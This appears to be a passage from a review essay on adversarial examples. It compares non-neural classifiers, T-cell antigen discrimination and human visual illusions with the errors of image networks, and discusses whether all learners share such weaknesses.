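| 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The convolutional networks were 98% to 100% accurate on all 15 tasks, but every one of them was easier to fool than the best classifier. The gap was largest for faces. Making the networks wider or deeper, or training them for longer or on up to a million images, made no real difference, which is evidence against a simple shortage of data as the cause. Adversarial training produced a robust network in only one of the settings Richardson and Weiss tried, and that network was clearly less accurate.

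The RBF machines were trained on the same images and were much more robust, so the proximity claim doesn't hold for every learner, at least for errors at the distances that fooled the convolutional networks. But the RBF machines made more ordinary mistakes, with accuracies between 86% and 100%. The linear machines were the most fragile, although they are also trained to keep their boundary far from the data. These tasks require a curved boundary and a linear machine can only produce a flat one, so training for a wide gap isn't enough without the flexibility to achieve it.

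The proof holds exactly only as the noise shrinks to zero, and the test images had noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The measured distances suggest that this was small enough. For male and female faces, the average distance from an image to the nearest sheet of the other category was 6.2, and fooling the best classifier took an average change of about half that. Richardson and Weiss used a simple gradient attack on the support vector machines, which could have made the machines look too robust, but a stronger attack gave similar results when they repeated some of the tests.

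Richardson and Weiss see their result as evidence against Ilyas and colleagues, who had found that standard training gives a robust network when the data contain no useful non-robust features. Whether it is depends on what counts as a non-robust feature. Suppose two parallel sheets of data are 6 apart and the gap is spread evenly over 10,000 directions. The sheets are then 0.06 apart in each direction, six times the noise. A classifier that used only one direction would be right 99.9% of the time, yet a change of 0.03 could fool it. The best classifier uses all 10,000 directions together, so fooling it takes a change of 3. The data therefore contain many features that are useful but easily disrupted individually, but a learner doesn't have to depend on just a few of them. Nakkiran had similarly objected that every dataset has non-robust features under Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

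On this reading, a network can go wrong by relying on predictive but brittle patterns, and standard training does not penalize it for using them. Boundary tilting also fits this reading, since there are thousands of directions off the sheets in which the images hardly vary.

Richardson and Weiss also trained the classifiers on real photographs, using five face tasks and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 categories, such as cats and deer. Again, the RBF machines needed the largest perturbations and the linear machines the smallest. But on the CIFAR-10 pairs, the RBF machines were on average 7% less accurate than the convolutional networks. Richardson and Weiss don't recommend going back to RBF machines, and hope that better regularisation will make deep networks robust.

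## Classifiers that are not neural networks, from decision trees to immune cells

The fragile linear support vector machines in Richardson and Weiss's tests show that adversarial errors aren't limited to neural networks. Researchers have also studied classifiers that work on quite different principles, including decision trees, which apply yes-or-no tests to single pixels; nearest-neighbor classifiers, which find the most similar training example; and immune cells, which have to tell foreign molecules from the body's own.

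### Support vector machines and decision trees

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files so that they got past malware detectors, including support vector machines. They first presented this work in 2013, the year Szegedy and colleagues described the same weakness in image networks.

An attacker doesn't need to search for a way to fool a linear support vector machine. The machine classifies an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values, so the shortest way across its boundary is to change each pixel in proportion to its weight. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this to machines that read handwritten digits, and an L2 change of 1.5 fooled them on nearly every test digit. For comparison, the digit network that Gilmer and colleagues examined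 had an error at an average distance of 1.3.

A decision tree applies a series of tests, each to one pixel, such as whether it is brighter than 0.5. The results lead to an end point, or leaf, labelled with a digit. A tree has no useful gradient, because changing a pixel does nothing until the pixel crosses a threshold. Papernot and colleagues instead started from the leaf an image had reached, looked for a nearby leaf with a different digit, and changed only the pixels whose tests separated the two. Raising a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 can be enough. The total change was about a tenth of what they used against the other classifiers.

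Combining many trees doesn't remove the weakness. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) examined random forests and boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the mistakes of the earlier ones. Trees only check whether pixels are above or below thresholds, so the number of cases is finite and a solver can find the smallest successful perturbation exactly. The forest misread 0.20% of ordinary 2s and 6s and the boosted trees 0.25%, but both were extremely easy to fool. Adding new adversarial digits at every round of boosting made the boosted trees much harder to fool, and their error rate on ordinary digits was 0.20%. Training was therefore at least part of the problem for trees, as it is for networks.

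Perturbations made for one kind of classifier can also fool another. Papernot and colleagues made adversarial digits for logistic regression, which scores each possible digit using a weighted sum of the pixels. A support vector machine misclassified 91% of them and a decision tree 87%. The neural network was the most resistant, with error rates between 1% and 38% depending on which classifier the perturbations were made for. Five different classifiers deciding by majority vote still misclassified up to 44% of adversarial digits.

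Attackers can use this against a classifier they know nothing about. Papernot and colleagues uploaded images of digits to Amazon's and Google's commercial services, which trained classifiers on them. They then used each service to label 800 images, trained their own logistic regression model on those labels, and altered digits to make that model misclassify them. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of the altered digits, and Google's misclassified 89%.

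These percentages probably overstate the extent of the shared errors. The attacks changed pixels by up to 0.25 or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see, although people can still read the digit. Random noise of that strength might also fool a decision tree fairly often. As with transfer between networks, the results support the shared-error claim only for learners trained on the same task with similar data.

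### When nearest neighbours are robust

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples, finds the k examples closest to a new input and takes a vote among their labels. With k = 1, it is easy to work out a distance within which no attack can succeed. Suppose the closest example with the right label is at distance a, and the closest with a wrong label is at distance b. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the right one is at most a + δ away and the wrong one at least b − δ. The answer can't change until δ reaches

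(b − a)/2.

This guarantee is large only if b is much larger than a, so the categories must be far apart and the training examples must lie close to any input the classifier is likely to receive. Suppose that every 32×32 colour image contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each value. Two noisy copies of the same picture are then about 7.8 apart. If the clean pictures of two categories are 3 apart, noisy copies from different categories are about 8.4 apart, and the guarantee shrinks to 0.3.

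Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) proved in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that, as the number of training examples grows without limit, the robust accuracy of a k-nearest-neighbor classifier with any fixed k falls to zero wherever the correct label is uncertain.

For example, suppose that in a region of smudged digits, 90% are 1s and 10% are 7s. With k = 1, the classifier is right when the new digit and its nearest neighbour have the same label, which happens 82% of the time. But the 7s are spread throughout the region, so as examples are added, the nearest 7 gets closer and a smaller change is enough to flip the answer. With k = 3, the attacker needs a spot where at least two of the three nearest examples are 7s. About 3% of spots are like that, so it takes more examples to bring one equally close, but it still happens.

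Wang and colleagues proved that the problem disappears if k grows quickly enough with the data. When k is at least of the order of √(dn log n), for n examples with d values each, the vote averages out such local accidents, and the classifier becomes as robust as the most accurate classifier possible. For 50,000 images of digits with 784 pixels each, this is about 20,600 neighbours. There are only about 5,000 examples of each digit, so nobody could use the rule in practice.

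Wang and colleagues therefore kept k = 1 and removed training examples instead. They kept every example whose label matched both a confident vote of its neighbours and the labels of all examples within a distance r. From the rest, they removed as few as possible to leave a gap between the categories, so that no two examples with different labels were within r of each other.

The thinned-out classifier worked best where the data were dense. On an artificial task with two values per example and another with seven measurements of shellfish, it withstood attacks of every size better than ordinary nearest neighbours. On 1s and 7s, with 2,000 training images spread through 784 dimensions, it did slightly worse than the ordinary version against small attacks and better against large ones. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) cites a proof by Amsaleg and colleagues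 that, under certain assumptions, the robustness of nearest neighbours also depends on the number of directions in which the data really vary.

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), perturbations of L-infinity size 0.5 reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy on handwritten digits to 0%, while nearest neighbours still classified 78% of the altered digits correctly. However, an attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can survive every attack of that size. The 78% mainly shows that these perturbations, which were made for the network, were poorly suited to attacking nearest neighbours.

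A more informative attack, designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers, moved each digit away from its closest neighbours in the correct category and towards those in other categories. The altered digits began to look like the digits the classifier labelled them as, so the new labels may not be mistakes.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers, like the RBF machines, are a counterexample to the proximity claim. If the categories are well separated and the examples dense enough, no error lies close to a typical input. Photographs vary in too many ways for anyone to collect examples that densely, so nearest neighbours don't provide a robust classifier for them.

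### How a T cell recognises a foreign molecule

T cells are immune cells that inspect the surfaces of other cells, which display fragments of the proteins inside them. Most fragments come from the body, but an infected cell also displays fragments of a virus. A T cell should respond only to the foreign fragments, which is a hard classification problem. According to Bourassa, Achar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the principles of T cell antigen discernment*, a single foreign molecule can activate a T cell, but the T cell may also have to ignore 30 million of the body's own molecules on one neighbouring cell.

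The best predictor of a T cell's response is the binding time τ, which is how long a molecule typically stays attached to one of the cell's receptors. Foreign molecules bind only 10 to 100 times as long as some of the body's own. In 1995 McKeithan suggested that T cells magnify this difference by kinetic proofreading:

1. A molecule binds to a receptor.
2. While it stays there, enzymes attach phosphate groups to the receptor's machinery, one after another, at a rate φ.
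3. If the molecule drops off, the receptor loses all of these groups and has to start again.
4. Only a receptor that completes all N steps contributes to the signal.

The chance of completing every step is

(φτ/(φτ + 1))^N.

With four steps and a rate of 0.1 per second, a molecule that stays bound for 10 seconds has a 1 in 16 chance of completing them, while one that stays bound for 1 second has a chance of about 1 in 15,000. A tenfold difference in binding time therefore produces a roughly 900-fold difference in signal.

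That still isn't enough, because the body's own molecules can be 100,000 times as numerous. In this example, their combined signal would be about a hundred times as strong as the foreign molecules' signal, so the cell needs some way to ignore quantity.

Biologists think that it uses a brake. In the models that Bourassa and colleagues describe, receptors that have reached an intermediate step m switch off the enzyme needed for the last step, and they do so for all receptors, not just their own. If L₁ molecules have binding time τ₁, L₂ have τ₂ and so on, the response is approximately

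(L₁τ₁^N + L₂τ₂^N + …) / (L₁τ₁^m + L₂τ₂^m + …).

When only one kind of molecule is present, the quantity L cancels and the response is τ^(N−m), so a threshold on the response sorts molecules by binding time alone.

### How weak molecules suppress the response

The brake has a side effect that immunologists call antagonism. Molecules that bind too briefly to trigger the cell can still apply the brake and so suppress the cell's response to a foreign molecule.

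Suppose the cell should respond to anything that binds for more than 3 seconds, and it meets 10 foreign molecules that bind for 10 seconds each. In the simplest model, with N = 1 and m = 0, the response is the average binding time, which starts at 10 seconds. Adding 10,000 molecules that bind for a tenth of a second lowers the average to 0.11 seconds, and the cell misses the foreign molecules.

A later brake solves most of this problem. With N = 4 and m = 2, the values that best matched the experimental curves in one set of models, the response to the foreign molecules alone is 100 and the threshold is 9. Adding the same 10,000 weak molecules lowers the response only to 91. But if they bind for 2 seconds each, just short of the time needed to trigger a reaction, the response drops to 6.3 and the cell fails to react. Experiments on real T cells also found that molecules just short of that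 binding time suppress the response most strongly.

Bourassa and colleagues cite a proof that a cell can't avoid antagonism altogether if it judges molecules by binding time and ignores their number. In outline, replacing one of many identical molecules with a slightly weaker one must lower the response a little. This is the same as removing one molecule, which changes nothing because the cell ignores quantity, and then adding the weaker one. Adding the weaker molecule must therefore lower the response.

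### The same attack on digits and on cells

Rademaker, Bengio and François (2019), in *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making*, showed that antagonism by many weak molecules is mathematically the same kind of attack as Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step gradient method. They treated each receptor as a pixel with two values, the rate at which a molecule binds to it and how long the molecule stays bound. Both values are zero for an empty receptor, which is like a black background pixel in an image of a digit.

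They then applied the gradient attack to the simplest model. To lower the response, the attacker shortens every binding time by ε, makes molecules with above-average binding times bind less often, and makes the others bind more often. Every empty receptor therefore acquires a molecule that binds rarely and briefly. If R receptors were empty and L held foreign molecules, the response falls by a proportion of about

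(εR/L) / (1 + εR/L).

With 30,000 empty receptors, 100 foreign molecules and ε = 0.01, that is a fall of three quarters, although no single value has changed by more than 0.01. The tiny changes add up across receptors as they do across the pixels of an image.

Rademaker and colleagues found that an attacker's best method depends on where the brake acts. When m is below 2, many small changes work, and following the gradient reaches the decision boundary almost immediately. When m is above 2, molecules that bind very briefly have almost no influence, and lengthening their binding time slightly hardly changes that. The gradient attack then needs thousands of times as many steps. Fewer, larger changes work instead, producing molecules that bind for just under the threshold time.

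They borrowed this protection for a small network that tells two handwritten digits apart. Before the network sees the image, a function replaces each pixel value x with

x^N / (x^N + θ^N).

With N = 5 and θ = 0.5, a black background pixel that an attacker has raised to 0.2 drops back to 0.01, and a white pixel lowered to 0.8 rises to 0.91. The gradient attack that had fooled the unprotected network no longer worked.

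Rademaker and colleagues then tried the other type of attack, switching a few well-chosen pixels fully on or off. They also averaged neighbouring pixels as a second defence. The attack still moved images to the decision boundary, but the altered images were now ambiguous to people too. One image between a 6 and a 9 looked like a 5.

The pixel function suits digits, which are mostly black and white, but photographs are full of intermediate values, and the function amplifies an attacker's changes to these. If an attacker can move a value of 0.5 anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the function's output can fall anywhere between 0.07 and 0.84. The cell's protection works because the inputs it must ignore differ from the ones that matter in one known way, their binding time. Nobody knows of a comparable measure that separates the misleading parts of a photograph from the rest.

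### How close the parallel is

Antagonism causes a real error, because the foreign molecules are still there when the T cell stops responding. Researchers have proposed that HIV exploits this error, escaping T cells partly by mutating into forms that suppress the response, and that some tumours do something similar. Mutation and selection would then play the role of an attacker's gradient search.

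The perturbations are harder to compare. Adding ten thousand weak molecules to ten foreign ones is a small change at each receptor but a huge change in the mix of molecules the cell encounters. Antagonism therefore supports the proximity claim only if a perturbation's size is the largest change at any one receptor, and then mainly for cells with an early inhibitory step. It is not evidence about whether errors fill large regions of the possible inputs. Nor can it show whether cells and image classifiers fail on the same inputs, since they have none in common.

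Immune cells and image classifiers are also less alike in their input dimensions than they first appear. Rademaker and colleagues count the cell's roughly 30,000 receptors as its input dimensions, compared with 784 pixels in an image of a digit. But the cell's decision depends only on how many molecules bind and for how long, not on which receptors they bind to, whereas moving a pixel can turn one picture into another.

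Bourassa and colleagues suggest that this may be an evolutionary defence. A protein fragment can have an enormous number of sequences, but the receptor reduces each to little more than a binding time, which leaves an attacker fewer directions to exploit. The idea is plausible but untested, and reducing the input to few dimensions can't be the whole explanation. A linear classifier also reduces a photograph to one number, yet tiny changes to the pixels can shift that number a lot. The cell probably benefits because a virus can't adjust each receptor separately. It can only change its molecules, and each change affects every receptor they bind to.

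The cell's protection also depends on the conditions in which its recognition network evolved. When researchers evolved such networks in simulation and tested them on one kind of molecule at a time, the resulting networks showed severe antagonism. When they repeated the process with the body's own molecules always present, the brake moved to a later step and the antagonism became much weaker. Rademaker and colleagues compare this change to adversarial training.

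## What triggers human illusions and what triggers network errors

People, unlike T cells, can look at the same pictures as image networks, so the two could fail on the same inputs. People also misjudge some images, seeing one grey square as lighter than another of the same shade, or one line as longer than another of the same length. Those who think every learner is vulnerable often treat such illusions as the human version of adversarial examples. Critics reply that the two have different triggers, so they can't come from the same weakness.

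### The checker shadow

Edward Adelson, a vision scientist at MIT, drew a green cylinder casting a shadow across part of a floor of light and dark squares. Square A is a dark square in full light, and square B is a light square in the shadow. B looks clearly lighter than A, but on the page the two are the same grey. Bach's *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion* lets the viewer cover everything except the two squares, which then look equal.

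The eye receives only the light that comes off a surface, which depends on both the paint and the lighting. Suppose light squares reflect 60% of the light falling on them, dark squares reflect 20%, and the shadow cuts the light to a third. Square B, a light square in shadow, then sends 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 of the full light to the eye, and square A, a dark square outside the shadow, sends 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. To judge how light the paint is, the visual system has to estimate the shadow and correct for it. It usually does this well. As Adelson notes in *Lightness Perception and Lightness Illusions*, a grey surface looks grey in both sun and shade, even though it may reflect far more light in the sun.

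The Perceptual Science Group at MIT lists the cues that the visual system uses in the checker-shadow illusion. A square that is lighter than its neighbours probably has light paint. Shadows often have soft edges while paint has sharp ones, so vision tends to ignore gradual changes in brightness. Where four squares meet in an X, the edges usually come from paint. All of these cues would lead to the right answer on a real floor, so the group says the illusion shows the success of the visual system rather than its failure. The Illusions Index's *Adelson's Checker-Shadow Illusion* attributes the error to the page having only a picture of a shadow, with no real shadow falling on it.

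A viewer who says "B is lighter" is therefore mistaken if the reference label describes the ink on the page, but correct if it describes the floor in the picture.

### The Müller-Lyer lines

The Müller-Lyer figure has two equal lines with short strokes, or fins, at their ends. The line whose fins spread away from it looks longer than the line whose fins fold back over it, as on a double-headed arrow. In one experiment, the line with the folded fins had to be about 28% longer before people judged the two equal.

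Psychologists don't agree on which assumption causes this. In 1963 Richard Gregory proposed that spreading fins look like the far corner of a room, where the walls meet the ceiling and floor, and that folded fins look like the near corner of a building. He argued that vision enlarges the line that seems farther away because, if two lines take up the same space in the eye, the more distant one must be longer. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, describe a rival account that doesn't depend on buildings. Howe and Purves used a laser to measure the distance to every point in outdoor scenes of grass, trees and gentle slopes. Where a scene matched the outline of the figure, the line with spreading fins was more likely to come from a physically longer object. The bias was also present, but no stronger, in scenes with buildings. Other explanations involve blurring early in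 vision, or a tendency to judge the whole figure, which is longer when the fins spread. Several of these mechanisms may contribute.

Researchers also disagree about how widely people see the illusion. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 cultures. The effect was large among American students but weak in many other societies, and the San of southern Africa hardly showed it. The team concluded that people learn the illusion from rooms with square corners. Amir and Firestone think this is almost certainly false. They point out that an earlier researcher, W. H. R. Rivers, had found the illusion weaker in one Indian group than among English people, but stronger in two others. Blindfolded people who trace raised lines with a finger feel the illusion about as strongly as others see it, even though people can't perceive distant corners by touch.

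Guppies raised in a tank with only gravel and plants learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When experimenters then showed them the Müller-Lyer figure, they chose the line with the spreading fins. Pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons also show the illusion, although one study of dogs didn't find it. If guppies have the illusion, it can't depend on growing up in a house, but researchers still argue about how much culture changes its strength.

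Someone who knows about the illusion and has just measured the lines still sees one as longer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took this as evidence that vision works without access to what the viewer knows. But the viewer can still give the right answer, and can also point accurately. *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* cites a review of 33 studies in which the illusion typically didn't affect people's pointing if they could see the figure as they pointed. This complicates any comparison with a network, because a person can have a wrong impression, hold a correct belief and point accurately all at once, whereas an image classifier has only one output.

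### The illusions beside an altered panda

Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so that a network labelled it "gibbon". The photograph is a good one to compare with human illusions because it is as unlike an illusion as any adversarial example.

| | Checker shadow | Müller-Lyer lines | Panda labelled "gibbon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and spread of the change | A large, visible shadow and the squares around it | A few visible strokes at the ends of the lines | Every colour value, each by too little to see |
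| Possible wrong answers | Lighter or darker | Longer or shorter | With a targeted search, almost any category the attacker wants |
| Who shares the error | Probably anyone used to shadows | Most people and many animals | Some other networks, some of the time |
| Role of context | Covering the surroundings removes the illusion | Removing the fins removes the illusion | The change covers the animal as well as its surroundings |
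| Change of view | Survives tilting or enlarging the page | Survives tilting or enlarging the page | Usually disappears |

Zhou and Firestone (2019) note in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that even a small rotation or rescaling usually returns an image like the panda to its earlier label. They add that in many such images the adversarial change is too small to affect how a monitor displays any pixel.

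Other attacks look more like illusions. LaVAN changes about 2% of a photograph's pixels in a patch near the border. The patch is visible and doesn't cover the main object, but the network labels a daisy as a jaguar. The error depends on context, as in the checker shadow illusion. Another attack gives a three-dimensional object a misleading texture that makes a network label an orange as a power drill from several angles and distances. So visibility, context and a change of view don't cleanly separate network errors from illusions.

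Human illusions and network errors are easier to tell apart by how freely someone can choose the wrong answer. Nobody knows how to add strokes to a drawing of a daisy so that people see a jaguar, then change the strokes so that they see a milk can. Part of this difference comes from the questions, though, because a person or network asked which of two lines is longer can give only a couple of wrong answers. Some classic figures do switch between categories. For example, people can see one drawing as a young woman or an old one, but neither answer is wrong because the artist drew both.

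### The argument from different triggers

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects to people who use illusions to play down the weakness of networks. Human vision isn't perfectly robust, he writes, but it is much more robust than current systems. Illusions take skill and effort to create, whereas a single step along the gradient fools a network on many images. He also thinks that evolution accepted errors on "a very tiny sliver of visual space" in exchange for great reliability everywhere else. Put as an argument against universality, the reasoning runs like this:

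1. Visible arrangements that exploit a usually reliable assumption trigger human illusions.
2. Changes that mean nothing to people trigger network errors.
3. If people and networks had the same weakness, the same triggers would work on both.
4. So people don't have the weakness that networks have.
5. So the weakness isn't a property of every learner.

The first premise is true of known illusions, but people find illusions by looking at things and noticing that something looks wrong, which favours errors that are easy to see and describe. If some odd pattern of static led a person to confidently give the wrong answer, people would be unlikely to find it by accident.

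Access also explains some of the difference in effort, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a person's. Finding a network's errors would take skill and patience too if engineers had to sketch pictures and show them to it one at a time. The effort that illusions require is therefore weak evidence of how many errors people make.

The second premise is true of the panda but not of the daisy, because anyone can see the patch beside it. Zhou and Firestone mention a colourful sticker that makes a network label a banana as a toaster, and the sticker looks quite like a toaster.

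The third premise is the one that fails, at least for most meanings of "universal". The two learners with shifted error stripes have the same weakness but share no errors. If a tester tried the first learner's errors on the second, none would work, and the tester might conclude that the second learner had no such weakness.

If the extent claim is true of both people and networks, the argument from untested inputs predicts that their errors will have different triggers. The two start with different built-in tendencies and learn from different experience. If nothing has selected their answers on unfamiliar inputs, there is no reason for them to be wrong on the same ones.

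The difference in triggers is therefore evidence against the shared-error claim, but not against the existence or extent claims. If anything, illusions support the existence claim for people, since a viewer who says that one Müller-Lyer line is longer is wrong. The difference in triggers doesn't settle the proximity claim either. If the panda's perturbation doesn't fool people, that shows only that their nearest error, if they have one, lies in another direction.

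Everyday experience is some evidence that small changes to an image don't fool people, but less than it seems. A critic could use it in place of the third premise, since a cat keeps looking like a cat even though the eye never receives exactly the same image twice. But these everyday changes are random, and standard networks also withstand small random changes. Everyday experience doesn't test people on changes found by searching for ones that cause errors.

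### Are illusions errors on unfamiliar inputs?

*Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* defends the opposite view. It argues that the visual cortex has learned from the real world to condense signals from the eyes into a summary made of objects. This process relies on assumptions, and someone who works out one of them can design a picture that violates it. Machine-learning researchers call a mistake on inputs unlike the training data an out-of-distribution error, and the essay treats illusions as the original, biological form of such errors.

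Unfamiliar input explains some illusions better than others. The checker shadow is hardly an unfamiliar input. A photograph of a real floor with a real cylinder would send nearly the same pattern of light to the eye, and the viewer's answer would be correct. Only the cause is unusual, because flat ink produced the pattern instead of a shadow. More experience could not fix this, because a classifier that receives identical patterns from a painted page and a real floor has to give both the same answer, and can at best choose the more common cause.

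If Howe and Purves are right, the Müller-Lyer illusion works the same way. In ordinary scenes, a line with spreading fins usually does come from something longer, so experience supports seeing it as longer. That makes these two illusions poor evidence for the argument from untested inputs, which concerns answers that experience never shaped, because both illusions come from a rule that experience, or evolution, tested thoroughly.

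Another objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that attackers can push a network to seemingly arbitrary wrong answers, whereas illusions all seem to belong to a small set of errors that people can explain. The commenter added that illusions are easy to notice, while some adversarial images are very hard to detect, and that each time engineers deal with one class of them, a slightly harder class appears. The essayist replied that most adversarial images work only on a particular model, and that people can move around a picture and look at it in other ways.

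One real difference between networks and people is that a search can steer a network's errors anywhere, which makes them look arbitrary. Nobody has shown anything similar in people. The fact that known human illusions are few and easy to explain is weaker evidence of a difference, because people found them by eye and kept the ones they could make sense of. Also, only the kinds of illusion are few, not the images that produce them. The Müller-Lyer effect works with semicircles, rows of dots and even faces in place of the fins, at any size and in any colours, so an enormous number of pictures can produce it.

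### Can people guess what a network will say?

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can predict a network's mistakes, which they shouldn't be able to do if people and networks had nothing in common. In eight experiments with 1,800 people in total, they showed participants both fooling images and perturbed images, and in most cases asked them to guess the network's answer.

Zhou and Firestone reported that in each experiment, between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people chose the network's label.

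| Images and task | People who beat chance | Average agreement with the network | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "think like a machine" | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
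| Images like television static, eight to choose from | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits, nine other digits to choose from | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch in the corner, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. A person who picked the network's label for two of the 48 images counted as beating chance, and so did half of those who picked it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have beaten chance by this standard. Of the 335 people who did the two versions of this task, none agreed with the network on at least half of the images. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, and much of the agreement on the others came from a few that looked like their labels, such as a chain-link fence.

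Dujmović and colleagues then changed the wrong labels that participants could choose from. One image, which a network labelled "volcano" with more than 99% confidence, has a bright orange curve. When the alternatives are random, the colour is enough to make "volcano" a good guess. The researchers replaced them with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also fit an orange curve. Over ten images, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives but only 28.5% of the time with competing ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

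Even if the researchers chose the alternatives to make the task hard, the network had those labels available too, along with nearly a thousand others, and was still almost certain of its answer. The image gives people only a rough hint about colour or shape, which fits dozens of objects, but it is enough for the network to pick out one.

Their remaining experiments support the same conclusion. When they generated new static images with the gradient, people matched them to the network's labels no better than chance, and no individual image was matched above chance. They also picked 20 images on which ten different networks largely agreed. Two networks chosen at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were competitive. People therefore do not generally share the errors that networks have in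 common.

Zhou and Firestone have a good explanation for the remaining agreement. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People distinguish the two, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels has to choose the closest one, as the participants did. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone would see a gibbon in the altered panda, even with only two labels to choose from, and suspect this is because human eyes can't resolve such fine detail. However, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that subtle perturbations can influence people.

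Limited eyesight can't be the main explanation for the fooling images. Dujmović and colleagues found that, within the same category, people could agree with the network's label well above chance on one fooling image and below chance on another, although the same method had made both and the network was equally confident in both. Some attacks also work by changing an object's colour or pose. People notice these changes and ignore them, but the network's answer depends on them.

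### Do networks see human illusions?

Models can also be tested on human illusions. In *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in a Computational Model of Biological Object Recognition*, Zeman, Obst and colleagues (2013) trained HMAX, a computer model that imitates the stages of object recognition in the brain, to sort lines into long and short. Once it could do this with over 90% accuracy, they gave it Müller-Lyer figures. According to their follow-up, *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion*, the model had the same bias as people, and in both the bias grew as the fins made a sharper angle with the line.

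People, fish and HMAX all make this error, probably because HMAX copies some of the early steps of biological vision. The shared error therefore doesn't show that every kind of learner will make it, but it does show that the contrast between human and machine errors depends partly on the task. Most networks are trained to name objects and aren't tested on comparing the lengths of lines.

A network can reproduce a human illusion for a different reason. The rotating snakes illusion is a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) discusses an artificial network that reproduced the effect. People see the rings move only because of small eye movements or blinks, and the network has neither, so its error must have a different cause. This still counts under the shared-error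 claim, since both fail on the same input, but it is not evidence of a common weakness.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, may have learned about famous illusions from internet text. Such a model may answer that squares A and B are the same grey without comparing them. A fair test therefore needs an altered copy of the image in which the squares are different greys. A model that still calls them equal is reporting an illusion that the copy doesn't contain. The wording of the question also matters. In the discussion under *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, the author points out that "are A and B the same colour?" has one answer for the image and another for the scene it depicts. A model that answers "no" could be seeing the illusion or correctly describing the floor.

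### Errors on distorted pictures

Illusions and adversarial images are both special cases that somebody designed. Blurred, noisy or faded photographs allow a more neutral comparison between people and networks, because nobody chose them to fool either one.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) analysed an existing collection of distorted pictures in 16 categories. They grouped the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy, so a blur and a loss of contrast counted as equally severe if people found them equally hard. They left out the most severe group, in which people were only guessing.

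One of their measures, error consistency, shows whether two observers get the same pictures wrong. Suppose that each misclassifies 20 out of 100 pictures. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about 4, so their results will match on about 68. If they are instead both wrong on 12 pictures, they are both right on 72, and their results match on 84. The increase from 68 to 84 is half of the possible increase from 68 to 100, so the error consistency is 0.5. The other measure, misclassification agreement, is how often the observers give the same wrong answer on pictures that both get wrong.

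People's errors were more consistent with other people's than with almost any model's, and no model came close to the human level overall. With moderate distortions, though, several models gave the same wrong answers as people nearly as often as other people did. Some distorted pictures evidently lead both people and models to the same wrong object. With faded pictures, by contrast, observers agreed about which ones were hard but gave different wrong answers.

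CLIP and BLIP, a similar network that also learned from captioned pictures, were the most consistently similar to people. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks were more similar to people than vision transformers, a newer design. Under severe distortion, the transformers were more similar, while the error consistency of the convolutional networks fell almost to zero for blur and random noise. These results give the shared-error claim some support on naturally difficult pictures, where people and models have lost the same information. They also show that the overlap depends on design and training, which is hard to reconcile with a universal set of errors.

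A network can also fail by keeping its answer when it shouldn't. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, used the gradient to alter photographs as much as possible while keeping the network's label correct. On CIFAR-10, he changed images by an L2 distance of about 16, roughly the L2 norm of the original image. The altered images looked like coloured noise, but the network still gave them their original labels with nearly 100% confidence.

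Borji mostly used a second network as a stand-in for people. It recognised 48.5% of the altered pictures, compared with about 15% of pictures with random noise of the same length. The attack therefore destroys less of the picture than noise does, and the images aren't as meaningless as they look, at least to another network. On larger photographs, a second network kept the label for only about 10%. In a pilot study, five people also did much worse than the attacked network, but that is too few people to say by how much. A network adversarially trained to 45% robust accuracy was just as easy to manipulate in this way.

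These pictures are more like the fooling images than like any known illusion, and they add to the evidence that networks make confident errors on images very unlike ordinary photographs. Part of the gap between people and the network arises because people in the pilot study could answer "cannot tell", while the network had to pick one of ten categories. But having to choose doesn't explain the network's confidence, because it could have spread its probability evenly over all ten.

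## Whether small perturbations change human and monkey perception

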